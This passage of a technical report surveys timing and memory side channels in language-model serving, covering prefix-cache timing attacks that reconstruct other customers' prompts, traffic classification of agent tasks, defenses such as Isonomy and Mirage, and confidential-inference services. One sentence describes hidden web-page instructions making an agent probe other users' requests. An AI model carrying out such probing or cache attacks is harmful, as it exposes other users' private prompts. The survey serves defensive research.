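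Even a single leaked bit can be sensitive if it reveals whether the answer was a refusal or a long explanation, so the designer has to choose length buckets that usually put both in the same bucket.

The service can also lower the limit. If it stops every answer at 512 tokens and pads shorter ones to that length, the ten answers take 5,120 steps, only 1.7 times the original number, and their lengths reveal nothing. But the 800-token answer loses its last 288 tokens, and a user who asks for the rest reveals that the answer exceeded the limit.

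Speculative decoding can still work with buckets if the program rounds up the number of checking steps instead of the number of tokens. An answer of 300 tokens that takes 110 checking steps would run for 128 steps. The program would also have to hide how many tokens it keeps after each check, for example by reading a stored context of fixed size each time. This would lose some of the speed gained from guessing ahead.

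### A schedule that rarely changes

In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) proposed a general way to limit how much timing can reveal over a long period. A separate component holds the program's outputs and releases them on a schedule based on when they are predicted to be ready. As long as the predictions are correct, the release times contain no new information. If an output is late, the component switches to a slower schedule, and the observer learns when this happened.

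For a language model, the schedule could start with one token every 20 milliseconds and double the interval whenever a token is late. If no token takes longer than 160 milliseconds, the interval can change at most three times. In an answer of 4,096 tokens, each change can happen at any token or not at all, so its timing reveals at most about 12 bits, and the three changes together reveal at most about 36. Without a schedule, a speculative decoder that advances by one to five tokens at a time could reveal up to 2.3 bits at every step, or 2,300 bits in 1,000 steps.

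The reduction in leakage depends on keeping the slower schedule for later answers, because every answer can leak again if the interval returns to 20 milliseconds each time. But if the slower schedule is permanent, one unusually slow token delays all later text.

The same method can hide an answer's total running time. The component releases the result after 256 steps if it is ready by then, and otherwise after 512, 1,024 and so on, which produces the buckets described above.

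Wei, Harris and colleagues show in *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels* that a limit on the total leak does not protect all inputs equally. They tried to identify, from the loading time alone, which of 200 popular websites a browser was loading. With predictive mitigation, the right website was among their three best guesses 10.7% of the time on average, but more than 90% of the time for almost 9% of the websites.

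The exposed websites had loading times close to a point where the schedule doubles, and answers could be exposed in the same way. If repeated answers to one question vary between 490 and 530 tokens, some will take 512 steps and others 1,024. An observer who sees this alternation several times can recognize the question, while questions whose answers always take the same number of steps are harder to tell apart. Moving the boundary protects this question but may expose another.

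### Hidden reasoning and tool calls

Many models generate a chain of reasoning tokens before they answer, and the model determines how many. Services often hide these tokens from the user, but they still delay the answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) cites a case in which one ordinary-looking prompt triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At 20 milliseconds per token, 500 hidden tokens delay the answer by 10 seconds and 20,000 by almost 7 minutes. Someone who sees only the encrypted traffic can measure this delay and estimate how difficult the question was for the model.

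It is better to pad the reasoning and the answer as one stream than to pad the reasoning separately, which would frustrate users by putting dummy steps before the answer. The server sends packets at a fixed rate from the start, with filler during the reasoning, and pads only the total length. The user sees the answer as soon as it is ready, and the observer cannot tell when the answer began. The total is longer and varies more than the answer alone, so the dummy steps at the end reduce throughput more.

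An *agent*, a program in which a model carries out a task in several steps, also varies in how often it calls the model and other tools. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic between a model and teams of two to five agents. The tasks fell into ten categories, including fixing software, analyzing contracts and answering medical questions. A classifier identified the category 85 to 86% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed all information about packet sizes and data volume, a classifier could still identify the category 54 to 59% of the time from the pattern of calls and pauses.

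By watching the traffic of just one agent, the observer could still reach an accuracy of 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organized. A classifier trained on one form of organization and tested on another was right only 52% of the time. All the agents used the same small model on a local server, so traffic from commercial services with many users may be harder to classify.

An agent could hide the number of calls by always performing a fixed number of rounds and filling the unused ones with dummy calls. This is feasible for tools that only read data and run inside the same enclave. A dummy search on an outside service costs money and adds delay, and the service can log it. Actions that change something, such as sending an email or making a payment, have no harmless dummy version, so anyone who can observe such an action knows that the task required it.

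## Can requests share a batch or a cache without affecting each other's timing?

On a shared server, the timing of an answer depends partly on the other requests in the queue and on text that other customers sent earlier. A customer can measure both effects by timing their own requests.

### How a server builds a batch

A graphics processor has to read all of a dense model's weights in every step, whether it works on one token or a thousand. Serving programs therefore use *dynamic batching*, which combines the requests that happen to be waiting. vLLM builds each step as follows:

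1. It reserves one token for every request that is already generating an answer.
2. It continues any prompt that did not fit completely in the previous step.
3. It admits waiting requests in order of arrival until it reaches the token budget. If the last prompt is too long, the rest of it waits for the next step.
4. It runs the model once on all of these tokens and sends out the results together. If work is waiting, the next step starts immediately.

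A scheduler that never idles while work is waiting uses the hardware efficiently, but each request's waiting time is then determined by how much work other users have queued ahead of it.

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and a full step takes 150 milliseconds. Ana, Ben and Cleo send prompts in that order, just before a step begins, and each wants a one-token answer. Ben's prompt has 1,000 tokens and Cleo's has 2,000.

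| Time | If Ana's prompt needs 1,000 tokens of work | If it needs 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 150 ms | Ana 1,000, Ben 1,000 | Ana 2,000 |
| 150 to 300 ms | Cleo 2,000 | Ana 1,000, Ben 1,000 |
| 300 to 450 ms | idle | Cleo 2,000 |

Ben receives his answer after 150 or 300 milliseconds and Cleo after 300 or 450, depending only on Ana. Without a cache, they can infer from these times how much work was ahead of them, but nothing about Ana's words.

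### Where the time saved by a cache hit goes

A prefix cache makes the amount of work depend on the prompt's words. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts have the same keys and values up to the first token where they differ. vLLM labels each 16-token block with a hash of its tokens and the previous block's label. When a new prompt arrives, vLLM can skip prefill for stored blocks until a label fails to match. On an Nvidia L40S GPU running Llama 3.1 8B, a cache hit on 4,096 tokens saves about 300 milliseconds.

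A shared cache saves computation because many prompts repeat the same instructions, documents or conversation history. But someone who sends a guessed text and gets a fast reply learns that another customer recently sent it. An attacker can reconstruct parts of a prompt by extending the guess a little at a time. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested a published attack of this kind on three undefended models. The attack recovered the first token of a private name or term in 92.4% of cases with a 14-billion-parameter model, 33.4% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 6.2% with a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Larger models take longer over prefill, so a cache hit saves more time.

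After an audit found that 7 of 17 commercial services shared caches between users, providers restricted sharing. *CacheSolidarity* reports that OpenAI now shares caches within an organization and Anthropic within a workspace, while vLLM shares them among all users by default.

A cache hit benefits other users as well as the person who sent the matching text. Suppose Ana's prompt has 3,000 tokens and the server has already cached the first 2,000. The timings in the table's left-hand column then apply instead of those in the right-hand column. The server does 150 milliseconds less work in total, and Ana, Ben and Cleo each receive their answers 150 milliseconds earlier.

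A small hit can have an equally large effect. If Ana's prompt needs 1,016 tokens of work instead of 1,000, Ben's last 16 tokens no longer fit in the first step, so his answer comes 150 milliseconds later. Cleo's last 16 tokens then spill into the third step. Sun and Xiao measured this case and found that a hit on one 16-token block let the next seven requests finish 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier. The hit barely changed the response time of the request that used the cache, so an observer timing that request could detect the hit with an advantage of only 0.07, compared with 0.987 from timing the requests behind it.

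The saving can also appear in the bill, in how long the server keeps a customer's own cached text, and in the speed of later steps, since a graphics processor runs faster after an idle period.

### What each customer may see

Suppose a customer sends a text and an observer later sends the same text, which produces a cache hit. If the customer had instead sent an equally long text that nobody else has, at the same time, the observer's request would have missed. To hide the hit, the service must ensure that the times, content, bills and error messages of all the observer's requests have the same probability distribution in both cases. If the distributions differ, the *total variation distance* between them is the largest advantage any test can have in telling the cases apart.

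The definition of obliviousness from the start of the report applies here, with the lengths and arrival times of other customers' requests public and their words secret. Ben may learn that Ana sent a long prompt, but not what it was about.

The requirement assumes that the other customer's answers have fixed lengths. In ordinary use, lengths vary and a longer answer stays in the batch for more steps, so other customers in the batch can learn something about its content even if the server has no cache.

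### Detecting a hit from the requests around it

Most published defenses compare the response times of requests that hit the cache with those of requests that miss. *Where the Savings Go* instead studied an observer who ignores the response to the guessed text and watches their own small requests, which enter the queue just before and after it. The server releases all the results of a step together, so the observer can count the steps in which these requests finish, and a hit reduces that count.

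To make the test realistic, the researchers replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure service on one vLLM server. When the server was idle or running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt detected cached texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of 0.980 to 1.000. At a quarter and half of capacity, measuring the response time of the guessed text itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for 1,024 tokens, because ordinary variation in queueing hid the difference. Counting steps is much less sensitive to this variation.

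An observer who answered "cached" only when the reading was clear was wrong in 1 of 782 cases where the text was absent. Many "cached" answers could still be wrong if most of the guessed texts are not in the cache. The researchers' lower bound on the share of "cached" answers that are correct is 62% if one guessed text in 100 is in the cache, and 14% if one in 1,000 is.

In a more practical test, a user asked questions about a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the server added relevant passages to each prompt. The observer knew when the user asked each question and had to identify which of four passages the server had retrieved first. The observer was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half load, compared with 25% for guessing.

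The method depends on few other requests arriving during the burst, which lasts tens of milliseconds, and on the text remaining in the cache. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mostly because the server had discarded the text to make room. With four servers, the advantage was 0.90 to 0.98 for 4,096 tokens but only 0.60 to 0.71 for 1,024. Processors with larger token budgets also made short texts harder to detect. All of these tests ran on the researchers' own servers, not on a commercial service.

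Defenses that disguise only the request that hits the cache leave this signal unchanged. Sun and Xiao assumed a perfect defense of this kind and found that, on an idle server, the surrounding requests still revealed the hit with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. One proposed defense adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, but with that noise the advantage was still at least 0.986 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more.

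### Why a visible benefit is also a signal

Sun and Xiao prove that no cleverer way of hiding hits can avoid the problem entirely. Take an ordinary account b that benefits because k other accounts have sent the same text. The proof has three steps:

1. Account b could belong to an attacker. If no attacker can detect one account's use of the text with an advantage above ε, then b's observations can change by at most ε when that account sends fresh text instead.
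2. Make this change for the k accounts one after another. Together, the changes can affect b's observations by at most kε.
3. After the last change, nobody else has sent the text, so b gains nothing from other people's copies. The original situation, with all the gains, is therefore at most kε away from a situation without any.

If b's benefit is measured on a scale of length R, its average is at most Rkε. For example, suppose response times lie between 0 and 1 second and ε is 0.01. If five other accounts have sent the text (k = 5), sharing can save b at most 50 milliseconds on average. If a hundred have, the limit is 1 second, which no saving could exceed anyway.

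The theorem is therefore strictest for text that few accounts share, which is also the text most likely to be private. For a popular system prompt, it allows a substantial benefit with little leakage about any one account. But if ε is zero, the benefit is zero however many accounts share the text, and only the provider can gain from the cache. The theorem applies to customers within ordinary rate limits, so it does not show whether a provider could pass the savings to very large customers alone.

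### Hiding hits completely

Zero leakage is possible in principle on one server. In Sun and Xiao's construction, the server runs alongside a simulated scheduler, the *lockstep replica*:

1. The replica receives the same requests but treats every hit on another account's text as a miss. It decides which tokens belong in each step.
2. The real server runs the same steps but skips the tokens it has cached.
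3. The real server then waits until the full step would have ended.
4. It releases all answers, rejections and bills at the replica's times.

In the example, the server would do nothing during the first step, and Ana, Ben and Cleo would receive their answers after 300, 300 and 450 milliseconds, as if the cache were empty. The provider would save the energy needed to process 2,000 tokens but could not use the idle time to serve anyone sooner.

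The proof requires that every real step finish by a deadline fixed in advance, that the server release results at exactly the planned times, and that each answer depend only on its own prompt and random seed. The other customers' answer lengths also must not depend on their content. Sun and Xiao have not extended the proof to several servers.

The waiting time is hard to set because nobody can measure how long a skipped computation would have taken. The deadline has to cover the longest plausible time, and the server must wait for it in every step that could contain a cache hit, even if none occurs. A 1,024-token hit saves 68 milliseconds once. If the uncertainty in the estimate is 0.13% of a full step, the accumulated waiting equals that saving after about 50 seconds of continuous prefill. With a cruder estimate that is uncertain by 16%, it does so after 0.4 seconds.

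The researchers tested the deadlines with the matrix multiplications of Llama 3.1 8B. An observer could distinguish cache hits from misses with an advantage of 0.98 without a safety margin and 0.55 with a 2% margin. A 5% margin hid the difference in the first experiment, but in a second experiment with a different calibration, margins of 3%, 5% and 7% left an advantage of 0.19 to 0.57. The processor ran faster after the pauses that hits created. The timer that released the results was also off by about 10 microseconds, and the exact error depended on the preceding pause.

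### Batch-invariant kernels

Ordinary serving software does not meet the condition that each answer depend only on its own prompt and seed. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because −100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to −100,000,000.

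A *kernel* is a program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Kernels often split a long sum differently for small and large batches, because the fastest split depends on the batch size. The other requests in a batch can therefore change the last digits of a customer's results. This usually has no visible effect, but if two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

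*Batch-invariant* kernels add numbers in the same order for a given request whatever the batch size, so the request produces exactly the same results whether it runs alone or with others. This removes one way in which other customers could affect an answer's length, and therefore its timing. It does not help with mixture-of-experts models in which different customers' tokens compete for limited space in an expert.

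Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of additions but not their timing. With these kernels, Cleo would receive the same token in both columns of the table, but still after 300 milliseconds in one and 450 in the other. A large batch would also still take longer than a small one. The lockstep replica needs the kernels, but the replica and its deadlines provide all the control over timing. The version of vLLM that Sun and Xiao used, 0.26, did not have them.

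### When other customers' load is invisible

This all assumes that the observer's requests queue behind the hit on the same machine. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) tested whether that happens on commercial services. They define *load visibility* as a customer's advantage in detecting, from their own requests, whether the service is also handling another request.

If other customers can barely tell from timing whether a request was sent, they can also barely tell whether it hit the cache. Let Λ₁ be the load visibility of a request that hits, meaning the largest advantage another customer can have in distinguishing it from no request, and let Λ₂ be the load visibility of the same request when it misses. By the triangle inequality, a customer's advantage in distinguishing the hit from the miss is at most Λ₁ + Λ₂.

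The researchers sent either a 64-token prompt or one of roughly 98,000 to 131,000 tokens to services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They then tried to tell which it was, once from that request's own first token and once from a short request they had sent just after it. These are the advantages:

| Service | From the request itself | From the next request | 95% upper bound for the next request |
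|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Google Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

The long prompt clearly delayed its own answer but had no measurable effect on the next request. A cache hit saves less work than these prompts added, so by the inequality above, its advantage should be at most 2 × 0.037 = 0.074.

The test does not show why the effect was absent. The providers decide which machine handles each request, so the observer's requests may have gone to different machines from the victim's. The researchers also sent groups of requests with the same cached beginning, which OpenAI directs to a machine that holds it. They again found no effect, but with fewer trials they could only establish an upper bound of 0.138. The result might differ if an observer found a reliable way to reach the victim's machine at a quiet moment, or if a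 provider changed how it distributes requests.

### Delaying only the request that hits

If users cannot observe the load, a service can let them all share the cache and delay only the answers that would arrive too early. A request's *miss twin* is the same request without access to text from outside its group, and Isonomy holds each answer until the miss twin's answer would have been ready. By default every request is its own group, so a request's timing does not reveal the text of other requests, even those from the same account.

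The system must first determine where the twin would have run. Services usually send a prompt to a server that has already cached its beginning, but the twin would have gone to the server that was best on other grounds, which has a different queue. In one test, ignoring this difference left a clear signal, with an upper bound of 0.433 on the advantage, compared with 0.074 when Isonomy used the correct server.

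It then estimates how long each of the twin's steps would have taken, using the formula

d = a₀ + a₁N + a₂ Σ nᵢ(sᵢ + nᵢ/2)

Here N is the number of tokens in the step, and request i contributes nᵢ of them, starting at position sᵢ in its prompt. The first term is a fixed time, and the second grows with the number of tokens. The third accounts for attention, since each token attends to all earlier ones, on average sᵢ + nᵢ/2 of them. After correction for each server, the typical error is 2.2 to 2.4 milliseconds per step.

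Even small errors in the estimate could reveal a hit, so Isonomy adds a random margin and holds both hits and misses until the resulting time. Only unusually slow requests come out later, and the designer can choose how rare these are. On average, the system delayed hits by 340 milliseconds and misses by 19.

In tests on two to eight servers, an observer could detect 16,384-token cache hits with an advantage of 0.93 to 0.98 without protection and at most 0.07 with it. The 0.07 comes from only 229 attempts per case, so the true value could be as high as 0.175. For 7,168-token hits, tests with thousands of attempts gave upper bounds of 0.045 or less with protection, but the advantage without protection was also lower, at 0.17 to 0.21.

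With this method, Isonomy kept 98% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing. A second version runs the twin instead of predicting it and fills the skipped positions with other requests' work. It kept only 48 to 77% of that throughput because it often finds no request of the right size and has to compute dummy tokens. Both versions needed changes to handle expert selection in mixture-of-experts models. Without those changes, the second version exposed cache hits in one such model with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87.

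*Isonomy* hides cache hits and still makes the service faster. This is consistent with *Where the Savings Go* because Isonomy does not guarantee zero leakage. The time it saves shortens the queues for everyone, and that speedup reveals some information about the hits. On a large service, each hit contributes too little for a customer to detect, though thousands of hits together increase throughput noticeably. The theorem allows this because its limit grows with the number of accounts. Isonomy would not be enough on a single server with a short queue, because other requests use the time that a hit saves, so the requests behind the hit would still finish earlier. A provider therefore needs to repeat the load test on its own service before relying on this method.

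### Testing Mirage and CacheSolidarity

Mirage also delays answers instead of repeating work. It counts how many different continuations of a sensitive beginning each account has tried. It doesn't delay the first. From the second on, it holds answers until about 97% of cache misses would have been ready and shifts the rest of the stream by the same amount. An attacker reconstructing a prompt has to try many continuations, which an ordinary user rarely does. In Yan and Zhang's tests, this reduced the success rate of three published attacks to 0.4% or less. Mirage also handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches for each customer.

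Yan and Zhang's proof covers only what the prober sees in their own response stream, not the requests waiting behind the one that hits the cache. One of Mirage's advertised benefits is that the processor can use the time saved by a hit for other waiting requests, and this is the saving *Where the Savings Go* detects. *Where the Savings Go* did not test Mirage, but its analysis of a defense that perfectly protects the request that hits should apply. Mirage randomizes the order of answers among probes with the same beginning, but that group excludes requests with unrelated text.

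A second weakness is that Mirage does not delay the first attempt by default. One attempt is rarely enough to reconstruct an unknown name, as Yan and Zhang argue, but it is enough to check whether somebody has used a particular document. An attacker with several accounts gets one undelayed attempt on each. Mirage has a setting that delays the first attempt too, but it slows answers for legitimate users.

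*CacheSolidarity* restricts sharing instead of delaying answers. It records which user created each cache entry. When a second user reuses an entry, the system serves the request normally but marks the entry. After that, users cannot reuse entries that extend it if another user stored them. The paper reports up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with separate caches.

Their security theorem excludes hits on the first entry of a prompt and on entries that the system has not yet marked. The developers consider these cases rare, since among the prompts they examined that contain a secret, an attacker would recover it on the first try in only 1.5 to 5%. As with Mirage, this reasoning holds when an attacker is reconstructing a secret, but not when the attacker is checking for a known text. Sun and Xiao detected the first reuse with an advantage of about 0.98. The marks also leaked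 information, because a mark left by the victim's request determines how much of a later prompt the server can reuse. Reading the marks gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection when the first-token times of cache hits and misses overlap, which happens on busy servers. This could disable protection too early, because the timing of surrounding requests can still reveal a hit. At half load, it did so even when the request's own time no longer did. Sun and Xiao could not test the switch because the published code does not include it, and they left the protection on throughout.

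For *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao compared these defenses on two servers. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the advantage for 7,168-token hits, using only the response time of the guessed text:

| Defense | First attempt | Later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | not measured |
| CacheSolidarity | 0.262 | 0.052 |
| Mirage | 0.257 | 0.029 |
| Isonomy, predicting the twin | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Both older designs hardly work until after the first attempt, then work well. The first-attempt figures are much lower than 0.98 because this comparison was run on heavily loaded servers without examining the surrounding requests. If Mirage delayed every request to close the gap, the first token would arrive 1.60 seconds later on average, compared with 0.17 seconds later for Isonomy.

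### Separate caches, fixed shares and dedicated machines

A service can avoid most of these difficulties by not sharing the cache. vLLM supports this with a *salt*, an extra value that it includes in the hash of the first block. Requests with different salts never match, even if their text is identical. Sun and Xiao measured the throughput of several arrangements on two servers, relative to unrestricted sharing:

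| Arrangement | Mostly continued conversations | Many documents shared across accounts | Recorded public traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isonomy, predicting the twin | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Separate cache per account | 95% | 80% | no account data |
| Separate cache per request | 38% | 43% | 72% |

Giving each account its own cache reduces performance only slightly when people mostly reuse their own conversations. Mirage and CacheSolidarity report larger gains over separate caches than this would suggest, probably because their tests involved more reuse between customers.

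An attacker can sometimes send requests from the victim's own account. A reseller may serve many people through one account, a thief may use a stolen key, or hidden instructions in a web page may make a software agent probe other requests. When Sun and Xiao tested probes from the victim's account, separate caches per account protected no better than unrestricted sharing. They recommend that whoever can tell the users apart, such as the reseller, supply a separate salt for each user. A different salt for every request closes the channel completely but prevents all reuse between requests.

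Salts don't hide ordinary load. In the first table of this section, Ben and Cleo could tell how long Ana's prompt was even without a cache. To hide this, a server can reserve a fixed share of every step for each customer. With four customers and a budget of 2,000 tokens, each would get 500 tokens per step. Cleo's prompt would always take four steps, or 600 milliseconds, instead of 150 on an idle server. The server would fill unused shares with dummy tokens, so if customers use a fifth of their shares on average, it does only a fifth of the useful work it could. Every step would also have to last as long as the slowest possible step, because attention takes longer in long conversations.

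Giving each customer whole steps in turn would be even less efficient. During decode, a step for one customer reads the same weights as a step for fifty, so taking turns loses most of the benefit of batching.

Releasing every answer at a fixed delay after its request requires no dummy work, but the delay must be long enough for the slowest request. In a replay of their own measurements, Sun and Xiao had to use a delay of 4.5 seconds to hide cache hits, which added 2.3 seconds on average. The delay hides hits as long as every answer is ready before its release. If the server falls behind, the timing of late answers again depends on other users' requests.

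The simplest solution is to give a customer a dedicated machine, where there are no other customers to observe or affect. Its cost depends on how busy the customer can keep it. The server in *Where the Savings Go* could handle about five typical chat requests per second. A company that sends that many loses little by having the machine to itself, while one that sends a request every ten seconds would use about 2% of the machine's capacity.

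## What do confidential inference services protect today?

Meta, Apple and Google run language models in enclaves for features such as summarizing a user's private messages. An enclave alone does not hide memory accesses or timing, so these have to be protected in other ways.

### Who is responsible for access patterns

In April 2026, Intel responded to Hornetz and colleagues, who had reconstructed prompts from a tokenizer's memory accesses inside an Intel confidential virtual machine. Intel said its architecture permits the observations the attack relies on, and that software inside the virtual machine can prevent such attacks by following Intel's side-channel guidance. It announced no change to its processors.

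OTRO, the oblivious tokenizer, shows that a software fix is possible. But Hornetz and colleagues point out that most deployments leave these leaks to application developers, who lack practical tools to measure or remove them. The researchers told Intel about the attack in November 2025. They also told companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

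Hornetz and colleagues recommend changes to software and hardware, including an oblivious tokenizer. They also suggest a monitor inside the virtual machine that watches for the unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses their attack causes. However, the host needs to observe a prompt only once, so the monitor's alarm may come too late to protect that prompt.

The hardware change would label each cache line with its encryption key. The host and the virtual machine use different keys, but the cache ignores the key when both access the same physical address, so the accesses conflict and the host can detect it. With labels, both copies could coexist in the cache without this conflict. The host could still track which pages the virtual machine touches, and preventing that would require a separate fix.

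Like Intel, AMD excludes side channels from the guarantees of its confidential virtual machines. *SNPeek*, a tool for measuring side-channel leaks, records page and cache activity from an AMD host.

Reviews of the hardware may also leave out these leaks. Google and Intel reviewed Intel TDX together in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities, one of which let the host take over a virtual machine completely. Intel has fixed all five. The review excluded leaks of memory access patterns, although the reviewers called them a known risk.

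### What the providers promise

Meta and Google hide who sent a request more thoroughly than they hide its length or timing. Apple tries to prevent the host from spying.

| Service | Memory accesses | Length and timing | Who sent the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing | acknowledged as outside AMD's guarantees | partly hidden | hidden by a relay |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers | host software restricted and open to inspection | not discussed in the announcement | attackers should be unable to target one user |
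| Google's Private AI Compute | not discussed | no padding when reviewed | hidden by a relay |

Meta's Private Processing summarizes WhatsApp messages and suggests wording, using AMD confidential virtual machines and Nvidia graphics processors. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026) acknowledges that AMD's protections do not cover side channels. The remedies it names are additional controls and, in some cases, software immune to such attacks.

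Some of the service's models classify their input, and the size of the traffic to and from such a model inside Meta's network could reveal the classification. Meta says it also designed the service so that the company cannot observe this size.

Requests reach Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the user's network address from Meta but cannot read the messages. Meta then assigns each request to a machine without knowing who the user is, so an insider who has prepared one machine for spying cannot steer a chosen person's messages to it. The insider could still observe any requests that arrive there, and the text of a message may identify its sender.

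Two security firms reviewed the service before its launch. NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reported 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end of the review. One finding concerned what an observer can learn from message length. The reviewers considered some risk from traffic analysis unavoidable in any practical system.

The other review found 28 issues, eight of them serious. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

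One of these issues was that the signed report phones use to check which program is in the enclave contained nothing specific to the current connection. Someone who had extracted an enclave's connection keys once, for instance through a side channel, could have presented the old report from their own server indefinitely, and phones would have trusted it. Meta now ties each report to a fresh random number from the phone. Trail of Bits attributes the problems it found to Meta's implementation, not to the idea of an enclave.

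Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips. In June 2026, it began extending the service to Google's data centers, using Nvidia graphics processors and Intel TDX, the technology that Hornetz and colleagues had attacked. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple does not rely solely on confidential computing to stop side-channel attacks from outside the virtual machine. Apple counts the host's software among the components users have to trust, so nobody may have administrator access to a running machine, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Patil and Lagar-Cavilla describe the open-source host software that Google and Apple developed for this purpose.

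This approach limits who can observe the trace but does not change it. The attack on the tokenizer requires a malicious host, and Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. But the announcement does not mention an oblivious tokenizer, and without one, the tokenizer's memory accesses still depend on the text. A flaw that let an attacker take control of an approved host would expose those accesses. Apple also said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

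Google's Private AI Compute uses AMD enclaves to handle requests from phones and runs the models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes encryption, strict access controls and third-party relays, but does not discuss padding, timing or memory accesses.

NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute service. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found that Google did not pad messages, so an observer could infer the length of each request and response. The time of a request can also reveal information, such as when a call or email arrived if the phone asks for a summary of each one. The reviewers advised applications that handle especially sensitive data to consider padding.

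Anderson and colleagues also found that timing could reveal who sent a request. A phone first proves to one server that it is genuine, then sends its request to another through the relay. If only one person is using the service at that moment, Google could match the two events. Google could also learn to recognize someone who regularly uploads large documents. Anderson and colleagues rated this a medium risk that would be difficult to exploit, and Google replied that the traffic of its many users makes such matching hard. The review did not cover the AMD platform, so it provides no evidence about memory accesses.

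### Memory inside the graphics processor

A graphics processor has its own caches and keeps the model in memory chips inside its own package. Designers of oblivious systems therefore often assume, as OTRO does, that the host cannot observe accesses to either.

If the assumption holds, most of the memory-access problem disappears for a dense model, apart from the tokenizer. The model reads its weights in a fixed order, and the operations that might not follow a fixed pattern, such as the embedding lookup and softmax, can run where the host cannot see them. On a single graphics processor, the host also could not see which experts a mixture-of-experts model reads, but it could still see how long each step takes.

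Nvidia's confidential mode partly supports the assumption. Meta reports that the mode locks debugging interfaces and performance counters. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it also disables detailed profiling and restricts precise timers to prevent leaks. The mode probably blocks the method used by Ding and colleagues, who measured each expert's load with an Nvidia performance tool. But Asad and Grunseid measured the mode's speed and did not test its security, and other ways to observe the memory may remain.

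The assumption also has known limits:

- **Physical access.** Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt the memory in its package. Meta mentions the risk that someone could insert a device to read the signals, but considers the tight packaging and high speed of the memory a protection.
- **Several processors.** Large models often need more than one graphics processor. The links between H100s are unencrypted in this mode. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts them, but message sizes can still reveal expert routing.
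- **Commands and copies.** The main processor still has to start each operation and exchange data with the graphics processor. The encrypted data passes through memory that the host shares, so the host can probably see when data moves and how much. For a dense model, this depends on the number of tokens and not on their content, but it still reveals when an answer ends.
- **Other customers.** SPARLEAK and two of MoEcho's channels relied on a program running on the same graphics processor as the model. The provider therefore has to give each processor to one customer at a time.

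### How much an enclave slows inference

Running a model in an enclave takes extra time even without any oblivious code. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, compared confidential and ordinary inference on the same server with eight Blackwell B200 processors. These are the losses in throughput:

| Setup | Loss |
|---|---|
| One processor, standard software | 35 to 39% |
| One processor, adapted software | under 1% |
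| Four processors, 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | about 1.5% |
| Eight processors, same model | about 3% |

Confidential mode slows the start of each operation but not the calculation itself. The main processor sends its commands over an encrypted channel, which increases the time to start an operation from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program with about 181 operations per decode step, the measured time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, and the slower starts account for roughly 2.2 milliseconds of that increase. When the researchers recorded the whole step in advance and started it with a single command, confidential mode added only 4%.

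Encrypting the links between processors also takes time, which is why the model lost more throughput on eight processors than on four. The loss is greatest for long prompts with short answers, because prefill sends a lot of data over these links.

Measured losses are larger on the older H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of two models on a single processor in Google's cloud. Throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential throughput.) The time to first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%.

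Qwen3-30B also reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40. An operator who tests only at low load could therefore underestimate how many machines the service needs. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 to 25% more capacity. They did not investigate the cause of the slowdown, so it is unclear how much software improvements would help on the H100.

These losses come from encryption and isolation alone. Any slowdown from an oblivious tokenizer, padding or running every expert comes on top.

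### Computing on encrypted data

With *homomorphic encryption*, a server can add and multiply encrypted numbers without being able to decrypt them. The user decrypts the result, which matches that of ordinary computation apart from possible rounding errors. *Multi-party computation* divides the data among several servers so that none of them can read it alone.

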